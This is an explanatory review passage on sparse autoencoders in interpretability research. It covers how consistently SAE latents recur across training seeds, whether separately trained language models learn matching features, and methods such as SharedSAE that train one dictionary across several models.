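Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. They then matched latents one-to-one between the SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. An earlier EleutherAI post reported 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia comparison, so we should treat the exact numbers with caution.

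They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that each training run would produce some unique latents, no matter how many runs there were.

Several training choices affected the overlap:

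- Wider dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents.
- Allowing more active latents per token reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- ReLU SAEs with the penalty on summed strengths overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of latents, though with smaller dictionaries.

Absorption might explain why dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, since they could absorb different words. EleutherAI favoured this explanation in its post, but the later paper expresses more doubt. Longer training increases absorption, yet it also made the dictionaries more alike.

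Many latents without a counterpart had good labels, so they are not necessarily noise, although shared latents had better labels on average. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in the detection test. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

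These experiments changed the starting weights but not the order of the data, so they may overstate how well independent runs agree. Sharing the starting weights can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, and they warn that reported matches between its layers probably depend on that shared seed. A fair baseline for a cross-model comparison should use two different seeds and the same SAE type, width, sparsity and matching rule as the comparison itself.

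### Stable and unstable latents

A comparison of two SAEs cannot tell a latent that nearly always recurs from one that recurred by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They chose one SAE as the reference and calculated how often each of its latents reappeared in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

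Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent *j* in SAE *k*, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, with many latents near 100%, a smaller group near zero and relatively few in between.

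To see which latents mattered, they removed random sets of stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Removing unstable latents still reduced explained variance only slightly, while removing stable ones reduced it far more. The pattern was the same for next-token loss when they put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2. Most of the signal seems to be in the stable latents. But these are averages over ordinary text, and an unstable latent could still matter on the rare passages where it fires.

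Stable and unstable latents also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only their labels. A high-scoring label did not guarantee that a latent was stable, though. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, but their labels could still score highly.

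The type of SAE made a large difference, as these results for the same layer show:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent, was more stable than the densest TopK SAE and explained as much variance, so stability and reconstruction don't always trade off.

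The effect of width was less consistent than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. As the dictionary for Pythia 160M grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4 but fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents in the main GPT-2 setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Lim and colleagues saw a more extreme effect of sparsity on Pythia-70M, using three dictionaries trained from different seeds. With 64 latents active per token, about 64% of a dictionary's latents recurred in both of the others. The share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256. Dead latents explain part of the last drop, but even among live latents the share was only 16%. A code that uses 256 active latents for an activation vector of 512 entries is hardly sparse, and it seems plausible that many different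 dictionaries would do about equally well.

### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same part of activation space. For example, SAEs trained from two seeds may represent the same plane using different directions within it. They tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The learned latents for these 20 still tended to occupy a similar subspace each time.

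Something similar happened in GPT-2. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. But the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. They were therefore much less tightly confined than in the invented data, where they lay in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a possible mechanism but have not proved that it explains every unstable latent.

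The same mechanism might cast doubt on *stable* latents, because where many directions crowd into one region, a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold by landing near an unrelated neighbour. Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to their expectation. They then checked whether matched latents fired on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so most matches appear to be genuine counterparts.

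Even latents that fire together can have different effects. In the dog and cat example, *d* and *a* + *d* both fire only on dogs, but removing *d* leaves "animal", whereas removing *a* + *d* leaves nothing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on image models. It compared how the model's output changed when a latent was removed with how it changed when that latent's one-to-one match from another seed was removed instead. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original latent.

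Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. These figures include pairs with low similarity, so they don't show how often a match above 0.7 fails. A rule that Li fitted to predict which pairs would pass is more informative. It required a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71, and was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. If language models behave similarly, 0.7 is a reasonable threshold for related directions but much too low for latents with interchangeable effects.

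### Training SAEs to agree

Some of the disagreement comes from the training method and may be avoidable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, point out that a standard SAE lets a latent's encoder and decoder directions drift apart. They calculated the product $w_{\text{enc}} \cdot w_{\text{dec}}$ for each latent and found two clusters, one of well-aligned latents and one near zero. Latents with higher values were more likely to reappear in another dictionary (correlation 0.65). For a single latent that rebuilds its input perfectly, the product must be 1, so they impose this value on every latent:

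$$w_{\text{enc}} = z + \frac{1 - z \cdot w_{\text{dec}}}{\|w_{\text{dec}}\|^2}\, w_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the free vector *z* and the decoder, and the second term sets the dot product of the encoder and decoder to 1. The encoder can still differ from the decoder in any direction perpendicular to it. If the decoder direction is (1, 0), the encoder could be (1, 0) or (1, 5). Requiring the two directions to be identical is stricter, but it worsened reconstruction in the experiments.

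Stability was measured by average best-match similarity. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and 20 active per token, aligned TopK SAEs agreed more closely across seeds than standard ones throughout training. Reconstruction improved in most settings, and dead latents nearly disappeared. Having fewer dead latents may account for part of the gain in stability, since the average includes latents that never learned anything useful. The constraint also doesn't settle the choice between parts and wholes, because the dog latent in the dictionary of wholes can use the encoder √2*d* with the decoder (*a* + *d*)/√2, and their product is exactly 1.

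During training, the method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) solves for a good sparse code for each activation before it updates the dictionary, instead of estimating all the strengths in one step. The paper also reports better agreement across seeds, on both vision and language models.

Researchers can also train several SAEs and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Its average score for automatic labels rose from 0.82 to 0.85, though two benchmark scores for isolating particular concepts fell slightly. Some latents moved towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

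### Is there one correct set of features?

Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if directions in activation space have meanings, it is natural to suppose that some "basic set" of them makes up all the others. They left open whether models are really composed of such features or whether features are just a convenient description, but they took the recurrence of features across models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. If a basic set exists, we might hope that larger and better dictionaries would come closer to it.

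Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, challenge the hope that SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of atomic features that can't be divided further. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some could replace similar latents already there. Others improved the smaller SAE's performance when added, which shows that it was incomplete. To test whether latents are atomic, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. Latents often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE.

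The stitching result is not much of a problem for the idea of a basic set, since we would expect a small dictionary to miss some features. The meta-SAE result is harder to reconcile with it, because larger dictionaries were supposed to produce simpler units and often produced compounds instead. As the dog and cat example shows, this can happen because compounds need fewer active latents. These results don't rule out a basic set, but they suggest that we can't find it just by training wider SAEs. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

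The stable latents are the best evidence on the other side, because something must be making dozens of training runs agree. The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter", and it does seem useful for screening out arbitrary latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that if separate runs disagree, they cannot all be recovering the same true features. But runs can also agree because they share a bias. A penalty on summed strengths pushes every seed toward *a* + *d* and *a* + *c*, even if the model's later layers use *a*, *d* and *c* separately.

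## Do separately trained models learn matching features?

Many latents in one language model match a latent in a separately trained model, meaning that the two are active on nearly the same tokens. These matches are somewhat less close than those between two dictionaries of the same model. Most of the evidence comes from small models trained on the same text, and the results for larger models depend on excluding most of the latents before taking any measurements.

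### Comparing latents by when they fire

Cosine similarity is no use for comparing features across models. Their activations may differ in length (512 entries in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M), and even in two models of the same size, entry 17 in one has no particular relation to entry 17 in the other. If we rotated everything that a model's layers write to the residual stream, and adjusted every layer to read the rotated version, the model's predictions would stay the same, provided rotation doesn't affect its normalization steps. Training therefore does little to favor one orientation, and two models that start from different random weights will probably end up with different ones.

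For example, suppose model 1 has activations of two numbers, with "French" in the direction (1, 0) and "question" in the direction (0, 1). Model 2 is an exact copy whose space has been turned by 60 degrees, so its directions are (0.5, 0.87) for "French" and (−0.87, 0.5) for "question". The cosine similarity between the two "French" directions is

$$1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.87 = 0.5$$

and it is also 0.5 for "question". Both pairs fail a threshold of 0.7, although the models are the same in every way that matters. Worse, "question" in model 1 has a similarity of 0.87 with "French" in model 2, so best match would pair these two and accept the result.

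Now run three tokens through both models:

| Token | Strength of "French" | Strength of "question" | Activation in model 1 | Activation in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1.73) |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | (0, 3) | (−2.6, 1.5) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

An SAE trained on model 2 measures activations along model 2's own feature directions. For token 1, it gives "French" a strength of 1 × 0.5 + 1.73 × 0.87 = 2, the same as in model 1. Over the three tokens, the "French" latent has strengths 2, 0, 0 in both models and the "question" latent has 0, 3, 0 in both, so each latent correlates perfectly with its match in the other model.

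Researchers therefore run the same text through both models and compare the latents' strengths token by token. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the strengths of two latents on token *t*, their correlation is

$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})(v_t - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2}}$$

Each latent's match is the latent in the other model that has the highest correlation with it. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a latent that is always twice as strong as its counterpart still scores 1.

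Comparing latents token by token requires both models to split text into the same tokens. For models that each know a single language, researchers have instead compared latents over whole sentences and their translations. The highest of many thousands of correlations will be well above zero even if the latents are unrelated, so researchers need to compare the result with one from random latents to see how much of it is due to chance. The objection that Olah and colleagues raised about neurons for fur and dogs' bodies also applies to latents.

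### From a new seed to a new architecture

An early comparison used two one-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. A transformer is the usual design for language models, in which each token's processing can draw directly on earlier tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on each model. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron.

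Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, because the two models share a design and a training corpus. For broader evidence, they point to similar features in earlier publications, which had found neurons for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), hexadecimal numbers and words in capitals in models with a different activation function. These examples are suggestive, but we can't tell from them how often a typical latent recurs.

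Bricken and colleagues also checked whether latents that fire together have the same effect on the prediction of the next token. In a one-layer model, each latent directly raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. The Arabic-script latents of the two models had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their effects correlated at only 0.23. A pair that fires on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between effects. Both latents in this pair strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and they differ only in their small effects on other tokens, many of which were probably implausible. The researchers then weighted each latent's activity by its effect on the token that actually followed. By this measure, latents that fired together also tended to help predict the same tokens.

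Such figures lack a baseline for how well two SAEs of the same model would agree. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, measured this for Pythia-160M, a transformer. They then made two harder comparisons, first with a Pythia trained from another seed and then with Mamba-130M, whose architecture carries a running state forward and updates it at each token instead of looking back at earlier tokens directly. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same corpus, the Pile.

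Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They recorded every latent's activations on a million tokens of web text and looked for each Pythia latent's best match in any layer of Mamba. As a control, they used random SAEs with the same number of latents and the same sparsity.

| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
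|---|---|
| the same model, different SAE seed | 0.806 |
| Pythia-160M from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| random SAE | under 0.2 |

These averages include every Pythia latent, even those with poor matches. The drop from a perfect 1 to 0.806 occurs without any change of model, and it accounts for about 60% of the gap between 1 and the Mamba score. Changing the model seed accounts for another quarter, and changing the architecture for the remaining 14%. These shares are rough, because averages of best matches don't necessarily add up and Mamba's 24 layers provide more candidates to match. But most of the mismatch seems to come from the SAEs, which fits the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose found within single models. This is a reason to train one dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards.

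The quality of matches varied widely. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and over 55% had one above 0.7. For more than 60% of latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best in the second Pythia, so the change of architecture made almost no difference to them. Neurons matched much less closely, with an average best correlation of 0.291. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 would usually have its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

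It is harder to say how high a correlation must be before two latents mean the same thing. In one pair that Wang and colleagues show, with a correlation of 0.83, both latents fire on the phrase "more or less". In a pair at 0.68, the Pythia latent's label is about "in" for location, while the Mamba latent's label covers both time and location. In a pair at 0.36, one label describes kinds of intellectual works and the other describes long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues also noticed that a higher correlation doesn't always mean a closer match in meaning, because complex features tend to correlate less than simple ones. A fixed threshold would therefore favour latents for single words and phrases.

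Models with matching latents can still have different circuits. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba continues repeated patterns in text with a circuit much like the one in transformers, but Mamba often stores information about a token at the next token's position, which they did not see in transformers.

### Matching latents and matching arrangements

Matching latents one by one doesn't show how they are arranged relative to each other. Suppose two models each have latents for "dog", "cat" and "car", and that matching latents fire on exactly the same words. The "dog" direction could still be close to "cat" and far from "car" in one model, and the reverse in the other.

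Conversely, latents can fail to correspond even when two models' spaces are exact rotated copies of each other. One SAE might learn the parts from the earlier example ("animal", "dog" and "cat") and the other the wholes. If a third of the tokens are about dogs, a third about cats and a third about neither, the "animal" latent has a correlation of only 0.5 with its best match in the other SAE.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the arrangement. They first paired latents by activation correlation and then compared the paired latents' decoder directions using two measures that ignore rotation:

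- SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) discards the directions along which the latents vary little. It then looks for combinations of the remaining coordinates in one space that correlate best with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations.
- RSA (representational similarity analysis) calculates the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the two sets of distances rank in the same order. In the dog, cat and car example, it would notice that "dog" has a different nearest neighbour.

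The models in each pair share a tokenizer and come from the same family. Here are three of the comparisons, with the scores for randomly paired latents in brackets where Lan and colleagues give them:

| Models and layers | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11, and Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
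| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 0.3 | not given |

Even the two models in the first row, one of which is a fine-tuned copy of the other, have an RSA score of only 0.25, so the scores are less weak than they look. In most pairs, the middle layers were the most similar, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to anything.

However, these scores cover a minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which a latent's five strongest examples included punctuation, a space, a line break or padding. They also removed pairs whose latents had no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents shared a partner. Usually 10–30% of pairs remained, but only 7% did in the Llama comparison. The random pairings show that correct pairing matters among the remaining pairs, but they can't show that the rest of the space is similar. Lan and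 colleagues claim only that parts of the spaces match.

Some of the filtering is reasonable. Of two latents that peak on an exclamation mark, one may respond to the name before it and the other to the food before it, so peaking on the same token is weak evidence that they match. But removing such latents also removes some that may represent context more abstractly. The correlations also come from small samples, about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma. The *PLOS ONE* latent fires on 0.02% of tokens, so it should fire about six times in 30,000, which is too few to match it reliably.

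The results show that individual latents can match across models without being arranged similarly. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score of 0.03. Faulty pairing may explain part of the low score. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing latents that shared a partner raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

Groups of latents about the same topic were often more alike across models. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 emotion latents scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. A list of keywords defined each group, a fairly crude method. Four of the Pythia-70M emotion latents fired on "free", which often has nothing to do with emotion. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the 21 country latents did not score higher than shuffled pairs by a statistically significant margin.

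To test whether the similarity could come from the text alone, Lan and colleagues randomized the weights of Pythia-70M, except for its token embeddings, and trained SAEs on it. When they compared these with the trained model's SAEs, only 1% of pairs survived the filters, and those had very low scores. This is evidence that the similarity depends on what models learn, but these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. SAEs trained this briefly kept just 2–4% of pairs even when neither model was randomized. It would also help to compare two randomized models with each other, because they might share simple latents for single tokens.

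SAE quality affects the scores so much that it's hard to compare them across experiments. Two of the briefly trained SAEs, from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70M, had an average SVCCA score of only 0.376. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score for two seeds was 0.94.

### Is one model a rotated copy of another?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) and McCann's LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal* (31 May 2026) both claim that separately trained models with the same architecture compute the same function in spaces that differ by a random rotation. If rotation is the main obstacle to comparing directions between models, we could try to undo it.

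Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ be tables of two models' activations on the same text, one row per token, with the averages subtracted. McCann looks for the rotation (or reflection) that brings them closest together, a calculation called orthogonal Procrustes:

$$R = \arg\min_{O} \|A_N\, O - A_0\|_F \quad \text{where } O^\top O = I$$

He then multiplies the second model's activations by *R* and passes them through the first model's SAE. In the 60-degree example, model 1's SAE reconstructs model 2's token 1 correctly only by using both latents, and it misses most of token 2 because ReLU removes the negative score. Rotating the activations back by 60 degrees raises the SAE's explained variance from 0.22 to 1.

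McCann tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another after a rotation, using nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M and a 104,000-parameter model that checks whether brackets match. On Pythia, one model's SAE usually failed on another model's activations without the rotation, with average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. A negative value means the SAE did worse than always guessing the average activation. After rotation, explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. An SAE for the final state of one Pythia model also failed on an early checkpoint of the same model, and a rotation restored much of its performance, but McCann tested only one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

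The experiments support the modest claim that directions can differ greatly between models and that a rotation brings their activations much closer together. They don't establish that the latents are universal, because high explained variance is easy to achieve. When McCann gave the small model's SAE random noise with the same average and covariance as real activations, explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. The noise contained no features and shared only the overall spread of real activations, and matching the spread of two sets of activations is a large part of what a Procrustes rotation does.

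A better test is whether each latent fires on the same tokens in both models after rotation. On Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. McCann describes the remaining difference as a small residual, but these correlations seem too low for that. The test is stricter than that of Wang and colleagues, though, because it compares each latent with itself rather than with the best match among many thousands of candidates.

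McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that their decoder directions matched, with average best cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. He concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces. This is puzzling because decoder directions have to add up to the activations, so if the activations are randomly rotated, the decoders should be too. The best match among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a similarity below 0.2, which fits the rotation test by Lim and colleagues.

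The SAEs may have changed little from their starting weights during training. McCann trained and evaluated them on 65,536 tokens, very few for this field, and does not report whether they shared starting weights. If they did, the high similarities could be left over from those shared weights. This would also weaken his criticism of earlier work. His post lists Bricken and colleagues and Lan and colleagues among those who report high decoder similarity across models, but both matched latents by activation correlation, which rotation does not affect.

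McCann's tests don't establish that the rotation *R* is *random*, though it can be undone either way. The distance between *R* and the identity matrix was almost exactly the expected value for a random rotation, √(2 × 512) = 32, and the angles by which *R* turns different planes were spread out as they would be for a random rotation. But moving each of the 512 coordinates along by one place, which is not random, also gives a distance of exactly 32, with perfectly evenly spaced angles. McCann ruled out simple reorderings of the coordinates, but the same kind of shift in a different coordinate system could pass all three checks.

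Both models in the experiment are very small. Pythia-70M has 71 million parameters, and McCann notes that nobody has tested the claim on models with 10 billion or more. He recommends rotating steering vectors before using them in another model, but he lists the benefit as a prediction, not a result. A rotation can only map between spaces with the same number of dimensions, so it could not map Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M.

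### Why separately trained models might agree

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives one reason to expect separately trained models to learn matching features. It holds that capable models converge on similar representations because they all model the same world, even if some learn from text and others from images. According to Lan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models get larger and their training improves. Koepke and colleagues challenged the hypothesis in 2026.

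The SAE comparisons above don't settle this dispute. Convergence means that similarity increases as models improve, but these experiments mostly measure how similar particular models are. Lan and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that models converge. The hypothesis is also mainly about which inputs a model represents as similar. Two models could match perfectly in this respect even if their SAEs divided their activation spaces into different latents.

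A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that the models learned from the same text. Both of Bricken and colleagues' models were trained on the Pile, as were Pythia and Mamba. Each pair in Lan and colleagues' study comes from a single developer, so the two models' training texts probably overlap a great deal. For example, the *PLOS ONE* latent recurred with a correlation of 0.98, but a model trained on novels would be unlikely to learn it. The Pile contains so many scientific papers that at least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal in a citation.

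## Can one dictionary serve several models?

One dictionary can reconstruct the activations of four small language models almost as well as four separate dictionaries. A label that clearly fits a latent in one model tends to fit it in the others too, but changing the latent's strength affects their output less consistently. Most of this evidence comes from SharedSAE, a 2026 method that trains a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards.

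### From matching latents to training them together

Matching latents after training is limited by how well the SAEs agree, and SAEs often disagree even when trained on the same model. If the models share a dictionary from the start, no matching is needed, because latent 17 in one model is also latent 17 in the others. Each model still has its own encoder and decoder, so the models share the numbered latents and their labels, but each latent has a separate direction in each model.

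Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method for training one dictionary on several models in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In a standard crosscoder for two models, each model's encoder scores every latent. The crosscoder averages the two scores for each latent and keeps the highest averages as a shared code, from which each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation. Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. One drawback is that the code depends on both models, so a researcher studying only one must also run the other.

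Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem in a method for vision models. At each training step, they pick one model *i* at random, encode its activations and use the code to reconstruct the activations of every model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\| A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \big\|_F$$

Here $Z^{(i)}$ is the code from model *i*, and $A^{(j)}$ and $D^{(j)}$ are the activations and decoder of model *j*. A latent is most useful if it helps to reconstruct the activations of all the models. The dictionary has 6,144 latents and was trained on three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT). After training, a code can be computed from any one model's activations alone.

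However, this method doesn't force two encoders to choose the same latents for the same image. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) tried it on an image model and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that links pictures with captions. Only 45.3% of the latents were active in all three. Their own method, also called SPARC, adds up the models' scores and applies one TopK to the total, so every model has to use the same latents. Each model's code must also reconstruct the other models' activations. With SPARC, 84.4% of latents were active in all three and the rest in none, since joint selection prevents a latent from being active in only some of the models. SPARC also scored higher on a measure of whether a latent represents the same concept in every model, with 0.80 against 0.22.

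In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that methods that let each model keep its own directions align only the numbering of the latents. They project the activations of several vision models into spaces of equal size and learn one set of shared directions, plus a private set for each model. The shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. Shared directions may help transfer a feature to a new model, but using the same label across models requires only shared numbering.

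### How SharedSAE works

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. It used Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and have four tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with at most 128 active at a time.

The first step is to align the models' tokens, because one model might treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The alignment procedure reads all four token sequences in parallel. If the next tokens don't match, it adds tokens for whichever model has covered the least text until all four have covered the same stretch. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of that stretch, where the model has seen all of it. In 93% of cases one token per model was enough. Only nine of about 11,500 chunks failed to align fully, but seven of those involved Khmer,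 Hebrew or Lao, because some tokenizers split single characters of these scripts into several pieces. The procedure might therefore work less well on a corpus that isn't mainly English.

Next, each model's encoder scores all the latents. Call the list of scores after ReLU $a_m$ for model *m*. The method divides each list by its length, adds the lists together and keeps the *k* latents with the highest totals:

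$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

Dividing each activation by its length gives the models equal weight. The typical size of an activation differs between these models by three orders of magnitude. In an early test without this step, Gemma had 93% of the weight.

In an invented example with two models, three latents and *k* = 1, model 1 has scores (4, 3, 0) and model 2 has scores (0, 300, 400). Adding them gives (4, 303, 400), so latent 3 is selected because model 2's scores are much larger. Dividing each model's scores by their length, 5 for model 1 and 500 for model 2, gives the models equal weight. The scaled scores are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so latent 2 is selected. Each model keeps its original score for that latent, so the codes are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 300, 0).

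Each decoder then reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's code. It also reconstructs the activation from every other model's code, after a rescaling to make up for the difference in size. In the example, model 1's code is multiplied by 500/5 = 100, which turns its 3 into 300, exactly the strength that model 2 has. The loss adds the average error of both kinds of reconstruction, plus a small term that helps to revive dead latents:

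$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m E_{m \to m} + \frac{\lambda_x}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m \ne m'} E_{m \to m'} + \frac{1}{32}\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

$E_{m \to m'}$ is the squared error in reconstructing model *m*′'s activation from model *m*'s code, divided by the squared length of that activation. *N* is the number of models, and the weight $\lambda_x$ is normally 1.

SharedSAE has to work when a researcher runs only one model, so in half of the training steps, a single randomly chosen model selects the latents for all the models. Ognev and colleagues call this solo TopK, and they call selection by all the models together joint TopK. In an early version trained without solo TopK, the solo code explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 73% when training included it.

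### Four models, one dictionary

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a dedicated SAE for each model and with the earlier joint methods, which they adapted to language models. The results are averages over the four models, on text that was not used to train any of the dictionaries. Latents were selected separately for each model, except with the crosscoder.

| Method | Explained variance | Cross-entropy recovered | Change in predictions (KL) |
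|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.274 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.330 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.515 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 1.534 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | 0.869 |

SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the dedicated SAEs. Its explained variance was at least 0.79 for every model, so if the pass mark is 0.79, the dictionary is faithful in the weak sense to all four models on this corpus. SharedSAE did less well in the last column, which shows how far a model's next-token probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. For Qwen3, the shift was two thirds larger with SharedSAE than with a dedicated SAE.

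SharedSAE's latents also fired on much the same text in each model. With solo selection, the median correlation between a latent's strengths in two models was 0.785. The median was 0.428 for latents from dedicated SAEs, each paired with its best match in another model. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median of 0.77, so a SharedSAE latent fires about as similarly in two models as matched latents do in two ordinary SAEs trained on one model.

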